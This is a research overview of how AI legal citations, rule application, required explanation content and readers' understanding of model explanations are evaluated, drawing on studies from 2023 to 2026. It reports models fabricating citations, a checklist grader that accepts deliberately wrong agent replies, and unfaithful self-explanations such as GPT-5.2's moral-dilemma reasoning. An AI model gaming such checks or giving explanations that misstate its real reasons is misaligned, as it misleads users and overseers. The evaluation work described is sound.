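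Validity can be harder still to check. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* test but which no court had overruled. A program that only checks whether the cited case is still valid would pass this answer, so the checker also has to establish whether the point of law is still valid.

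LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could fulfill the same promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. They consider misused real sources potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because a lawyer can notice the problem only by opening the source, understanding it and judging its authority.

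### Tests since 2024

Newer results suggest that legal answers have improved, but none comes from a repeat of the 2024 study. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and test different tasks.

*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, scores accuracy and authority separately. In July 2025 Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions without AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

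The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. The specialist products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for authoritativeness, meaning citations to relevant and valid law. One question asked about the law in all 50 states. ChatGPT and the lawyers both answered it correctly, but neither cited authoritative sources for most of the answer.

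All the AI products outscored the lawyers on every criterion. Vals AI suggests this was partly because the lawyers' shorter answers left out points on the graders' lists. The choice of products also limits the study. Companies could withdraw before publication, at least one of the participating companies is a Vals AI customer, and Legal IT Insider complains in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders are missing.

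A later test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), did include them. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people draw benefits while they start a business. Tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis for comparing the law of all 50 states got 58% and 64% right, when answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" too often, and half of its "yes" answers were wrong. The LexisNexis tool missed 71% of the laws it should have found. The researchers scored only the answers, not the citations, and Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to leave out context that the other tools received. The results are still good evidence that a tool with access to the right database can fail to find the right law in it.

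### Types of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in real court filings into five types. A citation such as "*Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338" gives the case's name, then the volume, series and page where the decision begins. The reference may lead to no case, or to a case with a different name. If the case is right, the filing may still give the wrong page for a particular point, misquote the decision or misrepresent what the court decided.

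The researchers first measured how often models invent citations. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations from the responses. They counted only missing cases and mismatched names as errors, so the true error rates are probably higher. About 25% of citations were wrong for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Later models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which take longer to check.

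Liu and colleagues then tested whether models can catch such errors. They collected 1,300 short passages with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contained an error. They had planted most of the errors in briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, and the rest came from models' summaries of cases. The models under test could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The table shows the share of each type of error that two of the models found in the 390 passages set aside for testing.

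| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | 100% | 100% |
| Name does not match the reference | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented decision | 83.2% | 60.3% |

Both models found every missing case and mismatched name, but did worse when they had to read the decision. Page numbers were hardest partly because publishers such as Westlaw control them. About a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

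High detection rates came with many false alarms. Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. A court clerk might prefer GPT-5 because it misses fewer errors, while a lawyer facing a deadline might not have time to check its false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in real filings, because about a quarter of the citations in this test were wrong and most lawyers make far fewer mistakes.

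The planted errors may also differ from natural ones. To create a misquotation, for instance, a model replaced one or two words with synonyms.

### When the source is missing from the collection

Many of the false alarms occurred because CourtListener could not find 132 of the real citations in the test passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it often looked for other evidence, such as decisions that cited the same case, and sometimes did not decide whether a citation was real.

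Lists that experts compile can be incomplete too. Afane and colleagues took their correct answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months on it each year. For business start-ups, the survey listed ten states. STARA, a research tool built by some of the same researchers, found nine of these and five more, all of which belonged on the list. After the researchers corrected such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They focused these corrections on STARA's apparent errors, so the scores for Westlaw and LexisNexis may also be too low, and comparing them with STARA's original 83% is fairer.

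Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, shows how far an incomplete collection can distort a score. Four models each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and a program extracted the articles of law that they cited. It looked these up in a citation graph, a database that records which articles each court decision cites. An article appears in the graph only if at least one of the collected decisions cites it. The score for each answer is

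citation grounding = cited articles found in the graph ÷ all cited articles

Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers using two versions of the graph. The sparse version, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records. The dense version, built from the same national register ten weeks later, had 331 million.

| Model | Average score, sparse | Average score, dense | Citations not found, sparse | Citations not found, dense |
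|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 129 of 483 | 1 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 90 of 424 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 87 of 386 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 80 of 361 | 1 |

If every missing article is treated as invented, the models' fabrication rate is 15% to 21% of citations with the sparse graph and 0.1% to 1.1% with the dense graph. The sparse graph's result seemed believable partly because it was close to Magesh and colleagues' 17% to 33%, but they counted whole answers with any serious error, not citations to missing sources.

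Ovcharov also used a separate register of legislation to check articles that the sparse graph had flagged in the answers of a fifth system, LEX Chat. The main comparison leaves out LEX Chat because it searches the same court decisions that the graph comes from. All 54 flagged articles were real, including six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences, the subject of the user's question. The four models' flags were hardly more reliable, since the dense graph contained all but four of their 1,654 citations.

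The sparse graph was in effect measuring how often courts cite an article. If a collection contains a random share p of all citation records, and courts have cited an article k times, then

chance that the article appears in the collection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The sparse graph had roughly one record for every 700 in the dense one. At that rate, an article that courts have cited 1,000 times has a 76% chance of appearing, while one cited 100 times has a 13% chance. A model that cites obscure but correct law will therefore seem to invent more citations. Ovcharov simulated sparse graphs with this formula, using no information about the quality of the models, and the simulated scores were within 0.018 of the real sparse scores on average. The close match suggests that coverage explains most of the effect, although real collections don't grow at random, since a court's decisions often arrive together.

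The models' ranking also changed, with Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from first to third and Nova Pro rising from third to first. But when Ovcharov repeatedly resampled the 100 questions, no two models differed reliably with either graph, so neither ranking means much. The ranking also depends on the method of averaging. Ovcharov averages over answers, but if we pool each model's citations instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes last with the sparse graph, with 73% of its citations found.

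The dense graph cannot distinguish the models because almost everything they cited exists. Each model had one citation that the graph lacked, so the small differences in their scores depend on how many other citations were in the same answer. Nova Lite's missing citation was apparently the only one in its answer, which would give that answer a score of zero and explain why the model came last. The other models' missing citations appeared alongside several good ones and lowered their scores less. Testing thousands of questions might reveal real differences in how often models invent articles, but the rates would all be very low.

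### What existence checks can still do

A missing source is worth investigating if the collection is nearly complete. The dense graph lacked four of the citations. Two were certainly invented, since the model cited article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193, and article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at article 1308. The third article was real, but no court in the collection had cited it. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code. Parliament may have repealed it, in which case the model cited outdated law rather than inventing an article.

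Four citations are few enough for a person to look up, whereas the sparse graph would have left 386 to check. An existence check therefore works well as a filter before a brief goes to court, but it is a poor measure of a model's reliability. However, Ovcharov's program recognised only articles of the constitution and 16 legal codes, so a model could have invented any other law without losing points. The dense graph also contains some faulty entries, including constitutional articles with impossible numbers, so the check might accept an invented citation that matched one.

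Such a score means little unless it is reported with the size and date of the collection used to compute it. Ovcharov can no longer rerun the sparse test, because routine maintenance overwrote that version of the graph within ten weeks.

Access to a good database of court decisions is uneven. Canada has CanLII, a free database with nearly all court judgments since 2001, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected people to check citations there with "a simple search". In the United States the most complete databases are commercial, so people without a lawyer, who may depend most on a chatbot, are the least able to check its citations. CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law, so someone can use it to find and read *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* without learning that the Supreme Court has overruled it.

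## How is compliance with explicit rules measured?

A model can cite a law that is in force but apply it wrongly to the case. It can also apply the law correctly but leave required information out of its explanation, such as the reasons a lender must give for refusing a loan. Measuring compliance therefore requires separate tests of whether the model applied the law correctly and whether its explanation includes the required information, since an explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

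### The right outcome for the wrong reason

To test whether an explanation applies a rule correctly, a checker writes the rule as conditions and exceptions, works out which of them hold in the case, and compares the results with the explanation. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, show why comparing outcomes is not enough, using a claim that deserves rejection for one reason but not for another. Here is a version with invented details. An insurer pays for damage if the policy covers it and the customer claims within 30 days, unless the insurer has waived the deadline:

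pay = covered and (claimed within 30 days or deadline waived)

A customer claims for flood damage after 45 days. The insurer had waived the deadline, but the policy excludes floods.

| | Rule run on the facts | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the damage | No | Not mentioned | No |
| The customer claimed within 30 days | No | No | No |
| The insurer waived the deadline | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
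| Outcome | Refuse | Refuse, because the claim was late | Refuse, because the policy excludes floods |

Explanation A should fail, even though refusing the claim is right. If a burst pipe had caused the damage and the policy covered burst pipes, the insurer would have to pay, but the reasoning in explanation A would still lead to a refusal. A checker can test variants like this to find out whether a wrong reason would lead to wrong decisions in other cases.

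Reasoning was already being scored separately in 2023, when Guha, Nyarko and colleagues released LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. LegalBench has two marks for explanations of how a rule applies. The correctness mark depends on whether the explanation contains errors, such as a misstated rule or an arithmetic mistake. The analysis mark depends on whether it draws the inferences that connect the facts to the conclusion. An explanation that only restates the rule and states the right result can earn the correctness mark but not the analysis mark.

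Zhao and colleagues checked the reasoning in more detail, using about 86,000 responses from six openly available models. The cases were about public policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. A language model extracted the stated grounds from each chain of thought without seeing the reference answer. An ordinary program then checked whether the response used the right rules, judged each condition correctly, had evidence for each judgement, combined the judgements as the rule requires and reached the right decision.

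On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The figure ranged from 76.7% for the weakest model to 24.8% for the strongest, which got 87.7% of its decisions right. Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the average by only about two percentage points.

An incomplete response can still be correct. The flood exclusion alone justifies refusing the claim, but a response that mentioned nothing else would count as incomplete if the reference also required a judgement on the deadline. The 40.2% therefore includes some sound arguments that left out a required judgement. The figure also covers chains of thought, which may be more or less complete than the explanation a customer would receive. The labels are fairly reliable, since the combined judgements of three experts matched 87% of them in a sample.

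### Baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes

The best-known test of rule application is *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which contains 95 real rules and 816 problems. Models calculate American Airlines baggage fees, work out US income tax, or decide whether a proposed basketball trade breaks the league's rules. For baggage and tax, the researchers turned the rules into scripts and ran them to get the right answers. For basketball, people who knew the rules wrote the cases and listed the rules each one needs.

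They use four measures:

rule recall = relevant rules the model applied ÷ all relevant rules

rule precision = relevant rules the model applied ÷ all rules it applied

application correctness = rules the model applied correctly ÷ all rules it applied

accuracy = problems with the right final answer ÷ all problems

One example is a bag that is both too heavy and too large. The overweight fee is $200 and the oversize fee is $30, but the airline charges only the higher of the two. Models often added the two fees and answered $230. If we count only these three rules, a model that gives this wrong answer has applied two of them, both correctly, so its precision and application correctness are 100% and its recall is 67%.

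Small error rates per rule add up quickly. If a problem needs ten rules and a model handles each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o applied 98.2% of its rules correctly and had a recall of 89.3%, but got none of the 100 answers right. The rules that models missed most often were mainly those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as the oversize fee. An explanation can therefore look thorough but omit an exception that changes the answer.

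The precision scores are less informative. Every model scored 100% on baggage and tax, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the clarity of those rules. But they measured precision by having GPT-4o fill in a form based on the correct calculation, and that form probably left little room to record an irrelevant rule.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, gave the 300 tax problems to three recent models, none of them its developer's strongest. They scored the models' answers twice because they found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key.

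| Model | Correct by the original answers | Correct by the revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.0% | 73.3% |

In 2024 the best model, o1-preview, got about 40% right when scored against the original answers. Basketball remains harder, with a best result of 44.2% on 156 problems in *Beyond Similarity* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 achieved this with a system that selected relevant rules for it. *Beyond Similarity* counts an answer as correct only if the verdict, the offending transaction and the responsible team are all correct, which rules out some lucky verdicts.

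A low score on such problems may mean that a model can't find the right rule or can't apply it. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately and together. It has 240 cases in which the facts are scattered across many files, as they might be in an office. The researchers tested 11 models on identifying the relevant rules, applying rules supplied to them, and doing both. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average on all three tasks, at 62.5%, 60.4% and 55.3% respectively. Supplying the right rules raised its score by only about five points, so most of its difficulty was in applying them to scattered facts. Its score with the rules supplied also varied by subject, with 86.4% on tax and 25.2% on the database system PostgreSQL.

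### Errors in the answer key

Running a rule as a program makes a test repeatable, but the program must implement the rule correctly. In the tax problems, the form requires taxpayers to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The benchmark's program left out the second step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. A model that followed the form was marked wrong. Xiao and Cai's correction changed 27 of the 300 answers.

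A program can also reach the right answer through incorrect steps, as explanation A did. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 rule problems with reference programs for working out the answers. In one case, a taxpayer, Alice, supports her father, Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but still reaches the correct total of $4,000. Testing only the program's answer would not reveal the error, and a checker who used its steps to grade explanations would reject a correct one that gave an allowance to each person.

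A scoring program can misread a model's answers. The published program for one set of LegalBench tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected correct answers of zero. When Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same answers, the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 correct out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

The problem remains when a model translates the rules. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write each set of *RuleArena* rules as a logic program. Other models then extracted the facts of each case, and a solver applied the rules. With GPT-OSS 120B extracting the facts, the solver got every baggage fee right, compared with 38% when the same model answered directly. This suggests that the model could extract the facts but struggled to apply the rules to them.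 On tax, the method scored 31% with each of the four models used to extract facts. The most likely cause is something they shared, either the translated rules or the faulty answer key. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps.

A checker should test the program on cases with known answers, including at least one case for each exception, and compare both its intermediate steps and its result with the correct ones.

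### Finding a flaw and explaining it

Lawyers also use models to find clauses in a contract that break a rule. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting flaws in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws contradicted either another part of the contract or the law. Four models had to say whether a contract contained a flaw. In a separate task, they had to mark the flawed passage, explain the problem and name any law it violated.

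The models were poor at detecting flaws as well as explaining them. No model exceeded 56% accuracy on any type of flaw, even though the question was yes-or-no. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flaws in one collection of commercial contracts, but only by answering "yes" so often that about half of those answers were wrong.

There was a clearer gap within the explanations, which scored higher for clarity than for accuracy or completeness. In one set of contracts, two automated judges rated Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for clarity, but 3.0 and 2.4 for accuracy and 2.5 and 1.9 for completeness. The other models showed the same pattern. These scores appear to cover only cases where the model had marked text that overlapped with a planted flaw. Every model named the right law in fewer than 14% of cases.

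All four models are now old, and the reference answers have weaknesses. A language model planted the flaws and chose the laws they were supposed to violate. A legal expert approved the categories of flaw, but the three people who checked a quarter of the examples were language technology researchers, not lawyers. The gap between clarity and completeness is large and consistent, so it is probably real, but the 14% may partly reflect mistakes in the reference answers about which law was violated.

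### What an explanation must contain

Some rules apply to the explanation itself. A US lender that refuses someone credit must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. These duties come from the regulation, so they apply to lenders that use AI whether or not separate guidance on algorithms is in force.

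Evaluators can turn the requirement to give specific reasons into a short checklist. Suppose a lender's scoring record shows that an applicant lost 40 points for a short time in their current job and 25 for high credit card balances. The lender treats both as principal reasons, and its score does not use income.

| Check | Compared with | Letter A: "You did not reach our qualifying score" | Letter B: "Length of employment; income" | Letter C: "Length of employment; credit card balances" |
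|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives specific reasons | The letter alone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Includes every principal reason | The scoring record | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gives only factors the lender considered | The scoring record | No factors given | Fail | Pass |

The first check requires only the letter, and letter B would pass it. The other two require evidence of how the lender reached its decision. If a language model made the decision, there is no scoring record to consult, so these checks become tests of faithfulness, in which someone changes the applicant's income or card balances and sees whether the decision changes.

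Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

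A checklist for Article 86 would therefore include an item on what the AI system did, which Regulation B does not require. If a European bank sent letter C, it would fail this item because it does not mention a system. It could pass by explaining that a program calculated a score and an employee reviewed it before refusing the loan, if that is what happened. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and lawmakers have postponed some of the duties for high-risk systems, so a checker has to establish which ones applied on the date of the decision.

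### A prescribed form and an unsupported claim

Checking an explanation's form separately from its truth is practical even with many texts. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain recommendations of hotels and instant coffee. Each explanation had to have two sentences and at most 50 words. In 790 of them, the model also had to mention a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or a hotel's Green Key certificate. Depending on the version, it had to state the attribute plainly, describe its benefits, or report what similar customers had done.

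An automated judge found that 99.4% of these explanations presented the attribute in the prescribed way. The judge did not know which version the model had been told to write. In a separate check, it found that the verified attribute supported 99.2% of the environmental claims. Two researchers labelled samples by hand and almost always agreed with the judge. The six unsupported claims were all slight overstatements, such as saying that recyclable packaging "will be recycled".

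The judge checked only what the explanations claimed about the attribute, so the 99.2% is not the share of explanations that were entirely true. One hotel explanation began by claiming that many guests booking in the area had chosen the hotel for its certificate. The certificate is not evidence of why anyone booked the hotel, and the model's instructions included the user's preferences and the hotel's attributes but no booking records. Because the model had to make "a concrete behavioral observation" about other guests, it could comply only by writing something unsupported.

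When explanations mentioned other customers' behaviour, 67% of participants chose one of the more sustainable options, compared with 54% when explanations stated the attribute plainly. A checker who verifies that required content is present should therefore also check whether the model had the information to write it truthfully.

### Words such as "reasonable"

Many rules contain terms that a program can't apply just by looking them up. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly applies to cars, but people can disagree about roller skates. Article 86 has the same problem because there is no fixed test for whether an explanation is "clear and meaningful".

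A rule that calls for judgement still needs someone to make that judgement when it is written as a program. Suppose landlords must give "reasonable notice" before a visit. The program can check compliance only after somebody has decided whether the notice was reasonable and entered the answer as a fact. Nair and colleagues had this problem with workplace conduct rules. Their logic programs did no better than models that judged the cases directly, and they concluded that a solver adds less when the policy calls for judgement. However, the direct answers were already 95% to 96% correct, which left little room for improvement.

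A single correct answer is a poor standard when experts disagree. If seven of ten housing lawyers consider 24 hours' notice reasonable and three do not, the best possible score against a randomly chosen lawyer is 70%. Xiao and Cai found a similar limit in PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether an AI agent's actions violated a policy. Its test set included 60 groups of cases with identical text but conflicting labels. Any system that gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least 61 of those labels. The conflicts may come from missing details or careless labelling rather than honest disagreement, but in either case a score that ignores them counts unavoidable mismatches as the model's errors.

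Rules can also be ambiguous even when all their terms are precise. In 94 of the 300 baggage problems, Nair and colleagues' solver found two or three permissible answers, partly because the policy did not specify which of several bags was free. The researchers chose the cheapest answer, which is sensible but adds to the rule.

For rules with open terms, a fairer method is to accept any conclusion that a substantial share of experts would accept and score the reasoning separately. A good explanation of the landlord's case would identify "reasonable" as the deciding term and give the facts on each side, such as the urgency of a repair or the tenant's working hours. A checker can also test for consistency without deciding what is reasonable. If a model accepts 24 hours' notice, it should accept 48 hours in an otherwise identical case.

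### Passing the checklist without helping anyone

Checklists can reward writers for including the right phrases, whether or not the text helps anyone. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace for AI agents, an agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but reversed the answer about the budget. The official scoring program gave them full marks because it checked the totals but not the budget answer.

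That checklist was incomplete, and adding an item would fix it. Letter C is a harder case because it meets all of Regulation B's requirements for a statement of reasons. The official commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is acceptable without any indication that it was too short. An applicant may still not know what to do next. More items would not necessarily help, since a model could pass them by adding a sentence of generic advice to every letter.

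But a letter that is pleasant to read and leaves out the real reason can do more damage. An applicant who never learns that card balances counted against them can't discover that the lender had the wrong balance on file. Required content therefore deserves its own score, as long as nobody treats that score as a measure of usefulness. Before relying on a checklist, testers can write some deliberately useless or wrong explanations and see how many pass, as Xiao and Cai did with the budget replies.

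## How can we tell whether users understand an explanation?

A lender's letter that gives "length of employment" as the reason for its decision may be clear to a loan officer but not to the applicant. Clarity depends on the reader as well as the text, so nobody can establish it from the text alone.

Smooth prose does not guarantee it. Suppose the welfare office in the invented case writes: "Having considered your circumstances with care, we have taken certain matters into account in your favour, and our guidance has shaped the outcome accordingly." The sentence flows, but the applicant can't tell whether they qualify. A list without a single full sentence would tell them:

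- Your monthly income: £1,450
- Deduction for disability: £100
- Income we count: £1,350
- Limit: £1,400
- Result: you qualify

Evaluators measure clarity by applying readability formulas or by asking readers to rate the explanation, answer comprehension questions, restate it in their own words, or make predictions about a changed case. The later methods demand more of readers and are harder to pass without understanding the explanation.

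### Formulas and ratings

The Flesch reading ease formula depends only on the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher Flesch reading-ease score means easier text. "Your monthly income is below the limit, so you qualify" has 10 words and 16 syllables, so it scores 61. "We said no as the sum was not the sum it had to be" has 14 words of one syllable each and scores 108, although the applicant learns almost nothing from it. Reversing the order of its words would not change its score.

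In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared readability formulas' scores with what readers learned. They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written summaries for people outside the field, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. On three formulas, GPT-4's summaries scored as significantly easier to read than the human-written ones, which did not score as significantly easier than the scientific abstracts.

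The researchers then asked 150 people without medical training to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and answer three multiple-choice questions about why the summarised study took place, how it worked and what it found. Ratings of GPT-4's summaries and the human-written ones were mostly indistinguishable, but people answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. The formulas had given GPT-4's summaries better scores, so neither the formulas nor the ratings predicted which summaries people would understand better.

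This comparison has two weaknesses. It used all 1,346 complete responses, although only 459 passed a later check for inattention and unusually fast or slow work. Readers also can't answer a question if the summary leaves out the answer, so the test measured completeness as well as clarity. Ratings did give some indication of understanding, since among the 459 checked responses, people who gave higher ratings tended to answer slightly more questions correctly.

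### Comprehension questions

Models did better in two other experiments, partly because those experiments compared their output with different texts. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini on 4,563 people. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned participants to read difficult passages on subjects such as law and medicine, Gemini's simplified versions, or both. Each passage came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

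People who read the simplified text got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for the original. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points. The gain persisted when people could not look back at the text, although they got fewer questions right overall. Whether a test should let readers look back depends on how the text will be used, since an applicant can keep a letter but a patient may have to remember what a doctor read aloud.

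Readers of the simplified text also felt more confident and found the task easier, so ratings and performance moved in the same direction overall. But confidence also rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, which Guidroz and colleagues do not list among the subjects where answers improved. Even with the simplified text, people got more than half of the questions wrong.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared personalised summaries of medical reviews with expert-written ones. Each of the 50 participants, none with a medical background, read expert-written summaries of three reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot questions, then read a model-written summary tailored to those questions. The average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones. Twenty-seven participants scored higher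 with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower.

Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, including simplicity and faithfulness to the source. But a person's ratings had almost no relation to their comprehension score, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. The higher average may not be due to personalisation, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first and the chat itself may have helped.

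The three studies are compatible, because a model's rewriting can be clearer than an expert's original but less clear than a summary a person wrote for the public. GPT-4 is also much older than the GPT-5.2 model behind the chatbot in *ReLay*.

### Restating the explanation

Multiple-choice questions give readers hints, and some people guess correctly. Asking readers to explain the text in their own words removes the hints. An evaluator can score the explanation like recall, by counting how many required points the reader makes. An applicant who says "I get £1,450, but they take off £100 because I'm disabled, so I'm under the limit" has understood the letter. One who says "my entitlement subsists" may only have remembered the wording.

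Guo and colleagues took each summary away and asked people to write down what they remembered. They found no significant difference in recall between the human-written summaries and GPT-4's. However, they scored each answer by how many words it shared with the summary, which rewards remembering the wording and penalises a good paraphrase.

In early trials, Guidroz and colleagues found written answers unreliable because many were too short to show whether the person had understood. They suspected that people on survey platforms were hurrying, so they switched to multiple-choice questions. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer is too short, but interviewing thousands of people is expensive.

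### Predicting a changed case

A reader may be able to repeat an explanation without being able to use it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed testing whether an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that penguins can't fly, its explanation has misled the reader about how it behaves, even though both answers are correct.

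*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version of the test. In the first phase, the reader sees the original case, the model's decision and a changed case, and predicts the new decision. In the second, the reader also sees the explanation and predicts again. The tester then runs the model on the changed case and compares its decision with both predictions.

Suppose a model refuses someone a hardship grant and writes, "We have refused your grant because you have £900 in savings. With less than £500, you would have received it." A tester prepares four altered versions of the case.

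| Changed case | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with the explanation | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of £300 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Savings of £480 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Savings of £600 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Savings of £300 and a past complaint about the office | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

Without the explanation, the reader expects the same decision every time and is right in two cases out of four. With it, the reader is right in three. The gain is 25 percentage points, but a reader who starts at 90% can gain at most ten. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

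normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Here it is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. A negative value would mean that the explanation had made predictions worse.

The reader made the wrong prediction because the letter left out the effect of the complaint. The letter was clear, since all four predictions made with the explanation follow from it. A low score can therefore mean that an explanation is unclear or unfaithful. Testers can tell which by comparing readers' predictions with both what the explanation implies and what the model does.

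Chen and colleagues mainly measured faithfulness. Their annotators had to pass a test, then judge what each explanation logically implied about the model's answers to other questions, leaving out questions on which it implied nothing. They also scored generality, meaning how varied the remaining questions were, because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question is of limited use. The annotators' predictions were right 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions. The annotators never made predictions without explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

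The method needs adjusting when a model writes free text, because nobody can predict its exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead took the points that an explanation led readers to expect and counted how many appeared in the new text. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81% to 89% of the expected points appeared in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% appeared in medical suggestions. The medical figure is less reliable because the model that split the explanations into points did so correctly only 57% of the time.

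### Do people predict better with explanations?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without explanations. Explanations raised their confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

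Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. They could mislead participants when they included a persuasive detail that did not determine that answer. For example, one participant reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, it would call police work dangerous.

People are expensive to test, so researchers often have other models make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, using 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. The models' explanations of their own decisions gave a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve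 into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

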